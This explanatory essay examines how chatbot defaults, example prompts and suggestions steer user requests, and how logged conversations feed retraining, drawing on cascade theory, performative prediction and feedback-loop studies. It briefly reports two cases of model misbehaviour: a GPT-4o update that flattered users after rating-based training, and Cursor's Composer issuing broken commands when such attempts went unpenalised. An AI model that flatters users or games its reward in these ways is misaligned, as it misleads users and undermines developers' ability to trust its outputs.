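# How Defaults and Example Prompts Shape What People Ask AI Systems and What Later Models Learn From

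## How interface choices reach a model's training data

AI chatbots accept almost any request in ordinary language, but a first-time user sees little more than an empty text box. Developers can affect what people ask by setting defaults (the settings that apply when the user chooses nothing), offering example prompts (sample requests that show what the system can do), and advertising particular uses. The product stores prompts and replies in a usage log, and some developers use part of the log for retraining, which means training a model again on data from when an earlier version was in use. A decision about one button on an opening screen can therefore affect a later model.

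How much interface choices affect training data is an open question. The main worry is that a growing share of all prompts will fall on a few topics, wordings or tasks. If example-prompt buttons narrow what people ask, and developers train the next model on the logged conversations, the training data could narrow too, perhaps more with each round.

### From a button to a new model

Suppose a chatbot's opening screen has a button that reads "Plan a week of cheap dinners". (The button is invented, but each step that follows occurs in real products.) Some users ignore it, some click it and send exactly those words, and others adapt the idea, perhaps asking for a week of dinners for a diabetic father. Kim, Teleki and Caverlee (2026), in *PromptHelper*, gave 32 people writing tasks with a chatbot that suggested follow-up prompts. Most said they modified the suggestions or used them mainly as inspiration.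 The sample was small and the behaviour was self-reported. Participants also had to copy a suggestion over before sending it, which probably leads to more editing than a button that sends the prompt in one click.

The exchange then goes into the log, where a clicked prompt may look the same as one the user thought up. The assistant from Algolia, which sells search tools for websites, answers a clicked question just as it would a typed one. Unless the developer also records the click, the log contains only the text.

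Developers then sort the logs. On personal ChatGPT plans, data sharing for training is on until the user switches it off, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, and on business plans it is off. So another default, in a settings menu, determines whether the effect of the dinner button can reach the training data. Developers also filter the remaining logs, for personal information among other things.

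A new model is trained on the remaining conversations, and its release changes users' requests again. OpenAI researchers list this as a major concern for their forecasts in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), since any release shifts the mix of requests, especially if users adapt to what the new model can do. Meanwhile, the product team chooses new buttons, possibly after reading the conversation logs.

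### The forms of steering

Opening-screen prompts are the most visible form. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom assistants, developers can set up to ten suggested prompts, which appear on the assistant's welcome page and can be used with one click. Copilot Studio sometimes generates these prompts from the assistant's description and instructions, so a sentence that a developer wrote to describe the product can become the first thing customers ask it. Slack lets app developers provide four fixed prompts or a set that changes with the situation.

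Prefilled text appears in the input box for the user to send, edit or delete. Microsoft's *Conversation starters*, a lesson for developers, describes sample prompts that go into the message box when the user selects them, so the user can change the wording before sending. In October 2026 OpenAI began testing a feature in its coding agent, Codex, that predicts the user's next message. After Codex replies, the prediction may appear in the box, and the user can accept it with the Tab key. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list the feature as on by default, though for now only subscribers to the expensive Pro plans have it.

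Autocomplete suggests whole queries after the user has typed a few characters. Google Cloud's *Configure autocomplete* describes how this works in Gemini Enterprise, a workplace AI product. The standard setting for website data draws suggestions from past searches. A query qualifies once at least three different users have entered it a total of eight times within a rolling window of months. These thresholds exist partly for privacy, to stop one customer's account number from appearing in another's search bar, but they also prevent rare queries from being suggested. When several queries are nearly identical, such as "Shoes for Women" and "Womens Shoes", the system suggests only the more popular one, which pushes people towards one wording without changing the topic.

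Follow-up suggestions appear after an answer. *Enhancing Discoverability in Enterprise Conversational Systems with Proactive Question Suggestions* (Shen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses Adobe's assistant for its Experience Platform, a marketing system, as its example. A new employee who asks how the platform calculates "profile richness" might then see a suggested question about what happens when the company exceeds its allowance.

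Default models affect what people ask less directly than example prompts do, since they supply no text, but the answers a user gets presumably affect what seems worth asking next. When GPT-6 reached ChatGPT's chat tab in October 2026, OpenAI gave Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers a version named Sol, and Free and Go users a different one, Luna. Until August 2023, new chats on the paid Plus plan defaulted to the older GPT-3.5 even if the user had picked GPT-4 the last time, so a person who forgot to switch would have learned the limits of the weaker model.

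People see advertised uses before they start typing. In September 2026 OpenAI announced interactive flashcards in ChatGPT and invited users to ask for a set on any topic or upload their notes. Its Academy site offers sample prompts by occupation, including one for IT staff that asks for a plan to improve system uptime based on six months of incident reports. A user who follows such advice types the request by hand, so the log doesn't show where the idea came from.

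### What developers do with the logs

The most obvious use is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples. Unless a user opts out, OpenAI may train ChatGPT on that user's conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, the entire conversation may still become available for training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks its consumer users to choose whether to allow training on their chats. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company keeps chats for five years if the user agrees and for 30 days otherwise. An example prompt that is removed from the opening screen after a month may therefore remain in conversations available for training years later.

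Ratings are used in a different kind of training, called reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal from users' thumbs up and thumbs down to an update of its GPT-4o model. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and the company began withdrawing it three days after the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly blames the ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and partly blames other changes in the same update. The episode shows that users' clicks can alter a model's manner within one training round, though the ratings' separate effect is unclear because the changes were released together.

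The round can also be very short. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding-tool company Cursor turns users' responses into reward signals for its coding model, Composer, and ships a new version as often as every five hours. The team's rule about which logs to keep changed the model's behaviour, a problem relevant to any loop of this sort. At one stage the team discarded examples in which Composer issued a broken command. Composer then began to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts were never penalised. The team fixed this by counting those attempts as failures.

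Developers also use logs to test models. Before releasing a model, OpenAI now takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply, has the new model write a replacement, and counts how often it misbehaves. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allow their data to be used to improve models. The resulting forecasts of misbehaviour rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If a button had led many users to ask for dinner plans in those months, the tests would also have contained many dinner plans, and OpenAI would know more about how the model behaves on those requests than on rarer ones. OpenAI found that differences between old and new prompts caused less of the error than flaws in the simulation did. This is mild evidence that the mix of requests changes slowly between releases, though the study measured rates of bad behaviour,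 not topics.

Finally, developers read logs to decide what to suggest next. At Adobe, Shen and colleagues sorted the questions that users asked after receiving an answer, using a sample of 250 real interactions. Thirty per cent of these questions expanded on the topic and 11 per cent followed up on the reply. Another 36 per cent were unrelated to what came before, and the rest fell into no clear group. The team built its suggestions around expansion and follow-up, so it had no category for unrelated questions, the largest group. The team wants product staff to repeat the analysis periodically as the user base grows, but later logs will include questions prompted by the earlier suggestions.

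### A loop without retraining

The feedback loop in the Adobe arrangement doesn't require a new model. A developer can create one by rewriting the buttons based on the chat history. In May 2026 the documentation of SiteGPT, which sells chatbots for company websites, listed "Update prompts based on common questions in your chat history" among its best practices. If a developer follows this advice with the dinner button in place, the history will contain many dinner plans, some of them only because of the button. By December 2026 SiteGPT had dropped the line from its page on conversation starters. The page now describes a tag that marks conversations visitors open by clicking a message button, so developers can exclude them before counting common questions. The tag does not mark conversations in which a visitor reads the button and types a version of its text.

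The loop is easy to see in Mantis, a small academic tool from MIT's computer science laboratory. Mantis' *Suggestions Legacy* documents an old panel that offers users up to three commands. The software searches the latest 100 log entries, across all users, for the commands that most often followed the most recent one. If it finds fewer than three, it fills the list with the most frequent commands overall. Clicking a suggestion adds an entry to the same log. If a command accounts for 30 of the 100 entries, one click raises its count to 31, provided the entry that drops out was for a different command, and everyone's next list reflects the new count. *Suggestions Legacy* warns that where few people use the tool, "the same few commands appear every time".

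### Common nudges and information cascades

The dinner button is a common nudge, meaning that it moves many people the same way without any of them seeing what the others chose. In an information cascade, people see earlier choices, treat them as evidence, and copy them even when their own information points elsewhere. In January 2024 OpenAI opened a store for custom versions of ChatGPT, with a leaderboard of popular and trending ones that could start a cascade. A user joins one if she passes over the writing assistant that suits her and takes the one at the top because she thinks so many people can't be wrong.

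Suppose 2 per cent of users want a dinner plan anyway, and the button persuades 5 per cent of the rest to ask for one. The share who ask is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or about 7 per cent. It stays there as long as the button and the users stay the same, and falls back to about 2 per cent when the developer removes the button. A developer who sees 7 per cent in the log may conclude that dinner plans are popular and keep the button, which prolongs its effect without making it stronger.

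A cascade has no such resting level, because each user responds to what earlier users did. A few early choices can determine the outcome, and the same crowd starting over might settle on something else. The two processes can look alike in a log, since both produce many similar requests.

Mantis and Google's autocomplete fall in between. Earlier users determine what the next user sees, as in a cascade, but that user may take the nearest button without concluding anything from its popularity. Early choices can still build on themselves because the software copies them.

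### Three views and five questions

One view is that the effects of small nudges from defaults and examples grow because users copy one another, developers copy what they see in the logs, and retraining builds the result into the next model, until use concentrates on a few tasks. A rival view is that people arrive with their own needs, so defaults and examples shift requests by a limited amount and the feedback loop stays stable. A third view is that good suggestions widen use by showing people tasks they did not know the system could do.

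These views differ on five factual questions. How often do people keep a default? If they mostly override it, there is little to amplify. How far do example prompts change what people ask, beyond supplying the wording for a request they already had in mind? Do users' requests become more alike? Which logged prompts reach the training data after opt-outs and filtering? Once a model trained on those prompts is in public use, does the loop amplify the original nudge or let it fade?

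## The case that small nudges grow into concentration

Example prompts could concentrate use on certain kinds of requests even if they influence only a few early users, as long as later users copy them. A model trained on the resulting logs may then get better at the popular requests, which gives the next users a good reason to keep making them.

Economists worked out the copying step long before chatbots existed, in two papers from 1992.

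### How a cascade starts

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) explains copying with two unfamiliar restaurants, A and B. A hundred people arrive one at a time. They all know that A has a 51 per cent chance of being better, and each also has a private hint, which may be wrong. Ninety-nine of the hints favour B, but the one person whose hint favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second person works out that her hint must have favoured A. That cancels his own hint for B, so he goes by the 51 per cent and chooses A too. He would have done so whatever his hint was, so the third person learns nothing from his choice, faces the same problem and also chooses A. All hundred end up in A, although their hints taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

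Everyone in the story reasons correctly, but the second person's choice hides his hint from everyone behind him. Banerjee shows that people might all agree in advance to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices, so that those choices reveal more of the hints.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) assigns probabilities to this process. In the simplest version of its model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, which could be a new way of using a chatbot. It is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 and costs ½ to adopt, so a person adopts if she thinks it is more likely to be worth 1. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability p. She sees the earlier decisions but not the signals behind them, and she flips a coin if the evidence balances.

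Suppose the signals are right 70 per cent of the time and the new use is worthwhile. The first person follows her signal, so she adopts with probability 0.7. If the second person's signal agrees with her choice, he does the same. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he flips a coin. Both adopt with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + ½ × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.595, and both reject with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195. They split in the remaining 21 per cent of cases.

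A third person who has seen two adoptions will adopt even if her own signal is bad. Two adoptions are about three times as likely if the new use is worthwhile as if it is not, and her bad signal favours the opposite conclusion by only seven to three. She therefore puts the chance that the use is worthwhile at about 57 per cent. Everyone after her also adopts regardless of their own signal, so the cascade has begun and later choices give no new information. If the first two people make different choices, those choices cancel out and the third person decides as if she were the first.

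| People so far | Correct cascade | Wrong cascade | No cascade yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 23.6% | 4.4% |
| Very many | 75.3% | 24.7% | 0% |

About a quarter of runs end with everyone making the wrong choice. One person acting alone would be right 70 per cent of the time, so the crowd does only about five percentage points better. If 101 people pooled their signals and went with the majority, they would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

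By the same arithmetic, a nudge too weak to change the choice of anyone deciding alone can change what a group chooses. Suppose users choose between two ways of using a chatbot, A and B, and an example prompt makes A seem slightly more likely to be the better one, by 51 to 49 as with the restaurants. Someone choosing alone would still follow her own signal. When people choose in sequence and can see earlier choices, the prompt settles every tie in favour of A, so a single choice of A at the start is enough to set off a cascade.

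If B is better, the chance that everyone ends up on A is x = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 × x. The first term is the chance that the first person's signal is wrong. The second covers the case where the first signal is right and the second is wrong, so they cancel and the process starts again. This gives x = 0.38, compared with 0.25 when coin flips settle ties. If A is better, it wins 89 per cent of runs, up from 75. Averaged over the two cases, a one-point edge in belief raises A's share of wins from a half to about 63 per cent.

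Bikhchandani and colleagues add that if the best-informed person decides first, everyone else copies her. A developer's example prompt might have a similar effect, since users can reasonably assume the developer knows what its system does well.

### Copying in experiments

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). An experimenter secretly picked one of two urns. One held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held the reverse. Each participant in turn drew a ball in private, put it back and publicly guessed which urn it was, earning money for a correct guess. The ball pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time. In 56 rounds, early guesses leaned far enough to one side to make a cascade rational, and cascades formed in 41 of them. Hung and Plott replicated the experiment in *Information Cascades* (2001) and also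 observed substantial cascades in a new version that rewarded people for conforming to others' reports.

These were short games with a right answer and known odds. Choosing what to ask a chatbot is more like choosing a song, where tastes differ and there are many options. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 participants, mostly young Americans, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. A fifth of them saw only the band and song names. The rest entered one of eight "worlds" at random and could also see how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero.

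The team ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world. In the first run the songs appeared in random order, so only the download counts showed what others liked. In the second the site listed the songs in order of downloads, much as software might rank suggested prompts by popularity. In both runs, downloads were less evenly spread in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts, and the difference was larger in the second run.

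The hits also differed from one world to another. A song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no download counts. Quality still mattered, if we measure it by that group's choices. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

Music Lab is the best evidence for the concentration view, but in its second run popular songs were also the easiest to reach, so some people may have clicked the top song simply because it was at the top. The two runs also drew different participants, 36 per cent female in the first and 74 per cent in the second, which makes them harder to compare.

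A larger difficulty is that inequality stopped growing, although copying did produce a more concentrated market than independent choice. Salganik and colleagues tracked inequality as participants arrived and found it relatively stable, so more participants would probably not have changed the results much. For AI use to keep narrowing, some further force, such as retraining, would have to drive it.

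### When early accidents last

Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of early events, so an early accident can determine the result permanently. The eight worlds of Music Lab show that different accidents lead to different hits. It is less clear that these effects would have lasted, and the cascade model itself gives reasons to doubt that they would.

In the model, people who join a cascade add nothing to the evidence of the few who chose before it began. A little public information can therefore break the cascade, even if that information is weaker than one person's private signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the chance of being in the correct cascade by the thousandth person when signals are right 75 per cent of the time. It is 81 per cent with no public information, 86 per cent if one signal on average becomes public along the way, and 98 per cent if ten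 do. They also describe a New Mexico village where the share of growers using a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947, then fell to 3 per cent by 1949 because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse.

Chatbot users get this kind of evidence quickly, because someone who copies a popular request sees the answer within seconds and need not ask again if it is useless. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, a paper in the *American Journal of Sociology*, describes how such experience could spread. Many people take the popular option, but a substantial number choose the best one instead. Their choices give others a reason to do the same, and the better option may eventually become the most popular.

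For an accident to last, popularity has to make the popular option more attractive in itself. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast cascades with cases like this, such as a video format that people choose because many others use it. In these cases, a longer bandwagon is harder to stop. Retraining could turn a cascade into such a case. If a model is trained on many dinner plans and gets better at them, users who compare its answers across tasks will have good reason to ask for dinner plans, even if they know that a button started the fashion. None of these experiments tested that step, since the songs in Music Lab did not improve when people downloaded them.

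### Can users see what others ask?

Most chatbot conversations are private, so users usually can't see one another's questions and copy them. A person who asks ChatGPT about a rash, for example, doesn't know what the previous user asked.

Bikhchandani and colleagues note that the theory doesn't require people to see each earlier choice, because a summary such as total sales can be enough. In their simplest version, the difference between the number of adoptions and rejections works as well as the full history. A list of trending chatbots or a popularity-ranked suggestion is a poorer summary, because it usually leaves out how many people saw the option and passed it over.

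Video apps have made people's prompts much more visible. OpenAI's Sora app, launched in autumn 2025, was a social network for AI-generated clips, with a scrolling feed, likes, comments and a tool for remixing other people's videos (*Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models*, 2026). It reached a million downloads within five days, according to *Dream machine* (2026). The public feed showed each video with its prompt, and *Measured from the feed* (2026) recorded about 3.3 million videos from it in 54 days. OpenAI closed the service in April 2026.

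*User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) found that Sora users treated prompts as creative property and warned one another about theft. The remix tool let people build on a video without seeing its prompt. Someone could therefore take up an idea from the feed without copying its wording, so a topic could spread while the logged prompts stayed quite varied.

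The best documented case of fashions in a chatbot's logs comes from Google's Gemini. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people used Gemini to make or edit images. They grouped similar conversations into clusters with software that kept individual prompts private, and found that 375 clusters matched trends reported in the press and on social media. One consisted of pictures of the user crying with celebrities in a convenience store at night, and another of Polaroid-style photos in front of a white curtain. Large numbers of people are unlikely to have come up with those scenes independently.

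Developers can also contribute to these fashions. Tucker-Ray and colleagues cite a 2025 press report in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, suggested a prompt for making miniature stadiums. They illustrate the sports trends in their own study with a miniature basketball arena, modelled on a social media post from December 2025. A developer's example can evidently spread well beyond the product's opening screen, although the study did not trace where any particular request came from.

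The study is also limited evidence of a cascade. The software analysed each conversation separately, so the team could not tell whether a user had pasted in a prompt found elsewhere. It kept these 375 clusters because they matched known trends, so their number does not measure the trends' share of all image requests. Another 456 clusters covered marketing, product pictures, education and architecture, and Tucker-Ray and colleagues conclude that people use the tool for much more than viral trends.

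Image fashions also seem to change quickly. *Training Data Attribution for Image Generation using Ontology-Aligned Knowledge Graphs* (2025) notes that a new image feature in ChatGPT led to a surge of pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, in 2025. The clusters that Google's team found a year later covered many other styles and scenes. This looks more like the theory's brittle cascades than like permanent concentration. But a short craze can still have a lasting effect on training data if the developer collects logs at its peak.

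Pictures and videos spread because people like to show them off. Few people would post a corrected spreadsheet formula or an explanation of their lease. Visible copying is therefore plausible for images and video, but much less so for most text requests.

### A loop that runs through the model

Users might influence one another without any direct contact if an AI model carries information between them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model of this in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. The mathematical model has N members, one AI and N−1 human users. All of them try to estimate the same unknown quantity, and each makes a new, noisy measurement at every step. Each user reports her current belief only to the AI, which combines the reports and tells everyone the result.

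The AI gives each user's reported belief a weight λ₁, which represents how strongly training on user data shapes the model. Each user gives the AI's reported belief a weight λ₂. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other's belief, 1 means treating it as equal to one's own, and anything in between means discounting it.

Confidence has an exact meaning here. It is the precision of an estimate, or one divided by its variance. If p is the precision of someone's own measurements so far, the members update like this:

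- each user's confidence = p + λ₂ × the AI's previous confidence
- the AI's confidence = p + λ₁ × (N−1) × a user's previous confidence

The users wrongly treat the AI as an independent source. Suppose a user is fairly sure of something. The AI combines her view with everyone else's and reports the result to her. When she treats that result as new evidence, she counts her own evidence twice and becomes surer, and the AI then learns from her increased confidence. The AI makes the same error when it treats users' beliefs as new evidence even though it helped to form them.

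Each trip around the loop multiplies recycled confidence by (N−1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is 0.9, a unit of confidence that leaves the AI comes back as 0.9, then 0.81, and so on, for a total of ten units including the original. This overcount is serious but finite, and everyone's estimate eventually converges on the truth as new measurements arrive. If the product is 1.1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the new evidence soon hardly counts.

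The threshold is therefore (N−1)λ₁λ₂ = 1. Qiu and colleagues prove that above it, the group's estimate has zero probability of converging on the true value. At exactly 1, the estimate still converges on the true value, but the members become overconfident on the way. All 15 simulated runs with the product at 1.1 settled on a false value. This is a strict form of path dependence, because the earliest measurements have gone around the loop most often and dominate the final belief.

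With 100 users and one AI, weights just above 0.1 in each direction are enough to meet the condition, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. But λ₁ is unlikely to stay fixed as the number of users grows, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group. If the AI effectively averages its users, so that λ₁ = 1/(N−1), the product is λ₂, and lock-in requires users to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Some people surely do on some subjects, but this condition is much harder to meet than the 100-user example suggests.

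The proof also does not establish how wrong the group will be. The final belief is roughly a weighted average of early measurements, so with many users it could be close to the truth. But the group certainly loses the ability to correct itself. Qiu and colleagues mention forces the model leaves out, including fact-checking by users and abilities an AI acquires without human data.

For prompts, the unknown quantity could be how useful the system is for some task. This fits only loosely, because a log records what people asked for but seldom how useful they found the system for it. A user who clicks the dinner button once may think the result was poor, but the log still contains one more dinner plan.

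Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model played an expert who read everyone's opinions and announced a combined view. After 200 rounds, the opinions had clustered near one extreme on each of the four topics, and the result held up across eight runs. The convergence may partly reflect the model's own leanings, since it played every part. The simulated people also received no outside evidence, and in the mathematical version such evidence pulls a group back to the truth when the loop is weak.

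## The case that users' own needs keep the loop stable

On this view, defaults and example prompts have limited influence because most requests come from jobs, homework, illnesses and landlords that the developer did not create. A tenant who needs to understand a lease will need to do so whether or not the chatbot shows a button for planning dinner. The button adds some dinner plans to the log, and these may influence the next model trained on it. But each new log also contains new requests that have nothing to do with the button.

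Users' needs could keep a chatbot's logs stable, much as outside evidence keeps beliefs stable in Qiu and colleagues' model. The theory of performative prediction gives conditions under which this would happen.

### Models that change their own data

Performative prediction is the theory of models whose deployment changes the data they are later trained on. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduces it with the example of a bank whose model predicts that a borrower is likely to default. The bank therefore charges her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Predictions can also make themselves false, as when drivers hear that a road is clear and fill it.

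Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model the developer releases. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed data with a distribution map, which gives the data D(θ) that would result from releasing each possible model θ. A model's loss measures how wrong it is on an example, and its performative risk is its average loss on D(θ).

A stable point is a model that has the lowest possible loss on the data it causes, so retraining on those data returns the same model. An optimal point is a model with the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data it causes. Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin that the two can differ.

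Here is their coin example with illustrative numbers. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the chance of heads is 0.5 + 0.2X before any model is released. Releasing a model that predicts a chance of 0.5 + θX adds 0.2θX to the true chance. If θ starts at 0, the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time when X is +1, so retraining gives θ = 0.2. Releasing that model raises the chance of heads to 74 per cent, so the next round gives θ = 0.24, then 0.248, and θ settles at 0.25. The model then predicts a 75 per cent chance of heads when X is +1, which matches the true chance.

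The optimal point is θ = ⅓, where the model predicts an 83 per cent chance of heads and the coin lands heads 77 per cent of the time. The model overestimates the chance of heads, but its average squared error is 0.183, against 0.188 at the stable point, because its stronger prediction makes the coin more lopsided and easier to guess. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) calls this way of reducing error steering, as opposed to learning. A developer who minimised performative risk over a chatbot's users would have a reason to make their requests more predictable.

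Plain retraining doesn't look for such gains, because it takes the latest data as given. If it settles, it does so at a stable point, which need not be good for users. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model causes never count against it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that accurate prediction is always possible, however strongly predictions affect events, but that the resulting predictions are often undesirable.

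### How weak the influence has to be

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the model's influence is small compared with the curvature of the loss. The proof uses three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, is how far the data can move when the model moves by one unit.
- γ, the curvature, is how steeply the loss rises on either side of the best model. In a steep bowl, a small push to the data hardly moves the lowest point.
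- L, the smoothness, is how much a change in one example can alter the slope of the loss.

One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εL/γ. If ε is less than γ/L, this factor is below 1, and retraining leads to the same stable point from any starting model. With a factor of 0.5, the effect of an initial nudge at least halves every round. In the coin example, the factor is 0.2 and the stable point is 0.25. The distance from that point starts at 0.25 and shrinks to 0.05, then 0.01, then 0.002.

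Retraining can fail to settle if small changes in a model's predictions cause jumps in the data. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is always 0 if the model predicts ½ or more, and always 1 otherwise. The retrained model then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026) argue in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that such jumps are common, since doctors, for example, treat patients whose predicted risk passes a cut-off. They call the usual assumptions that limit a model's influence "patently false in practice". Chatbot products have cut-offs too, as does Google's autocomplete, which suggests a query only after it has been entered enough times, so one more person typing a query can change what thousands of people see.

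Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that just beyond the limit on ε, finding a stable point becomes as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a standard example of a hard problem. This holds even for squared loss and data that shift linearly with the model. Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the developer pick a model at random from a fixed mixture for each prediction. A stable mixture always exists, however strongly the model influences the data. But stability here means only that no single model would do better on the pooled data, which could still be very narrow.

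*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) brings users' needs into the theory most directly. In its setup, each round of data combines a part that responds to the model with an outside part that does not. If the outside part is always at least half of the data, retraining can tolerate twice as much sensitivity to the model, and if it is nine-tenths, ten times as much. This is good support for the needs view, provided most prompts are of the outside kind. But outside needs also change, with exam seasons, elections and new tax forms, and if they change quickly, a model trained on last season's requests is always out of date.

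### Retraining when the influence is strong

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can recover what people want even when the model's influence is larger than anything users bring, if their wants have some effect on the data. Hardt starts from the position that influence of this size is normal. He cites *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024), which reports an experiment measuring how far a search engine can steer web traffic by rearranging its results.

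Hardt's example is a video platform, where people watch a video for longer if it is good and also if the platform predicts long viewing and so displays it prominently. Suggested prompts could work in the same way. Suppose that a chatbot gives each kind of request a score f, which is its predicted number of uses per day, and displays high-scoring requests more prominently. Average real use is then

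αf* + βf

where f* is users' own need for that kind of request, α is the strength of this stable signal, and β is the strength of the score's influence on use.

At each retraining, the software picks the new score a that minimises the average of (a − use)² + δa². The second term is a penalty on large scores, and the developer chooses its size δ. If m is the average use, the quantity to minimise is (a − m)² + δa², plus a constant that does not depend on a. Its slope is 2(a − m) + 2δa, which is zero when a = m/(1 + δ). Putting in the formula for average use gives Hardt's update rule:

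f(t+1) = [αf* + βf(t)] / (1 + δ)

A score stops changing when it reaches αf*/(1 + δ − β). Each round multiplies the distance from that value by β/(1 + δ). For positive β, the scores converge if β is less than 1 + δ.

Suppose people's need for help is 20 for leases and 10 for dinner plans (in thousands of uses per day). A launch campaign has pushed the dinner score up to 50, while the lease score is 20. Let α be 0.1, so need has only a weak effect on use. The table gives the dinner score and then the lease score.

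| Retraining rounds | β = 0.9, no penalty | β = 1.5, no penalty | β = 1.5, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 and 20 | 50 and 20 | 50 and 20 |
| 1 | 46 and 20 | 76 and 32 | 38 and 16 |
| 5 | 33.6 and 20 | 393 and 178 | 13.4 and 7.8 |
| 10 | 23.9 and 20 | 2,997 and 1,380 | 4.7 and 4.9 |
| 20 | 14.9 and 20 | about 173,000 and 80,000 | 2.2 and 4.1 |
| Resting value | 10 and 20 | none | 2 and 4 |

With β at 0.9, nine-tenths of each score's excess carries over to the next round, while need adds the same amount every round. The campaign's effect fades and the scores end at the true needs, but the lease score takes 14 rounds to overtake the dinner score. That is about three days if a developer retrains every five hours, as Cursor has done with its coding model, but seven years if it retrains twice a year.

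With β at 1.5 and no penalty, both scores grow without limit, and the dinner score stays more than twice as high as the lease score even though the need is half as great. This is an extreme case of the concentration view, and it resembles the lock-in that Qiu and colleagues found above their threshold. A penalty of δ = 1 cuts the multiplier to 0.75, so the scores converge. They settle at only half of real use, but in the right order. Developers normally use such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise in its training data, whereas Hardt uses them to control feedback. He also shows that if only the order matters, rescaling all the scores to a fixed overall size after each round works for any positive β.

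A developer could measure β from two retrainings. In the last column, the dinner score falls by 12, from 50 to 38, and then by 9, to 29. The ratio of the second fall to the first is 0.75, and multiplying it by 1 + δ gives a β of 1.5. This works only if β and users' needs stayed the same throughout, which is doubtful for any product that people are still getting used to.

Buttons cause a more serious difficulty because developers give them to only some requests. Hardt's formulas allow β to differ between inputs, so each input can have its own resting value. Suppose the dinner request has a button and a β of 0.9, while the lease request has no button and a β of 0. With no penalty, the dinner score settles at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and the lease score at 2. The loop is stable but permanently ranks the two requests in the wrong order. Users' needs still limit the button's effect, but the limit is ten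 times the use that dinner plans would get without the button.

### Mixtures of human and generated text

Hardt assumes that a share λ of each new training set is text from the previous model and the rest is new human text. With unlimited data, the retrained model reproduces this mixture exactly, so each round multiplies the model's difference from human text by λ. Even if λ is 0.9, the difference falls to 35 per cent of its original size after ten rounds and 12 per cent after twenty.

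If all the data are generated, the idealised model does not change. Real models train on limited samples and can get worse, as they have in experiments on model collapse.

Hardt also considers a developer who keeps adding to one pool and never deletes anything, which makes recovery much slower. If a tenth of each addition is human text, halving the remaining difference takes about a thousand times as many rounds as the developer has already run. A button that distorted early conversations would affect the pool for a very long time.

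Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, had reached a similar limit for models that label data. Suppose each training round adds at most a small error to some bias, such as the share of female health workers that a model labels as nurses. The total bias then never exceeds that error times (m + k)/m, where m is the number of new human labels per round and k is the number of new model labels. With one human label for every nine from the model, the total bias is at most ten times the error added per round.

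The size of the error depends on how the model chooses its answers. If two-thirds of the female health workers in a set of photographs are nurses, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes nurses from doctors, a model that always gives the most likely answer labels them all as nurses, which makes the next dataset more biased. The proportion stays the same if the model instead picks "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments on generated text, toxicity and repetition grew over the rounds, but much less when the model sampled its words at random than when it searched for the most probable text.

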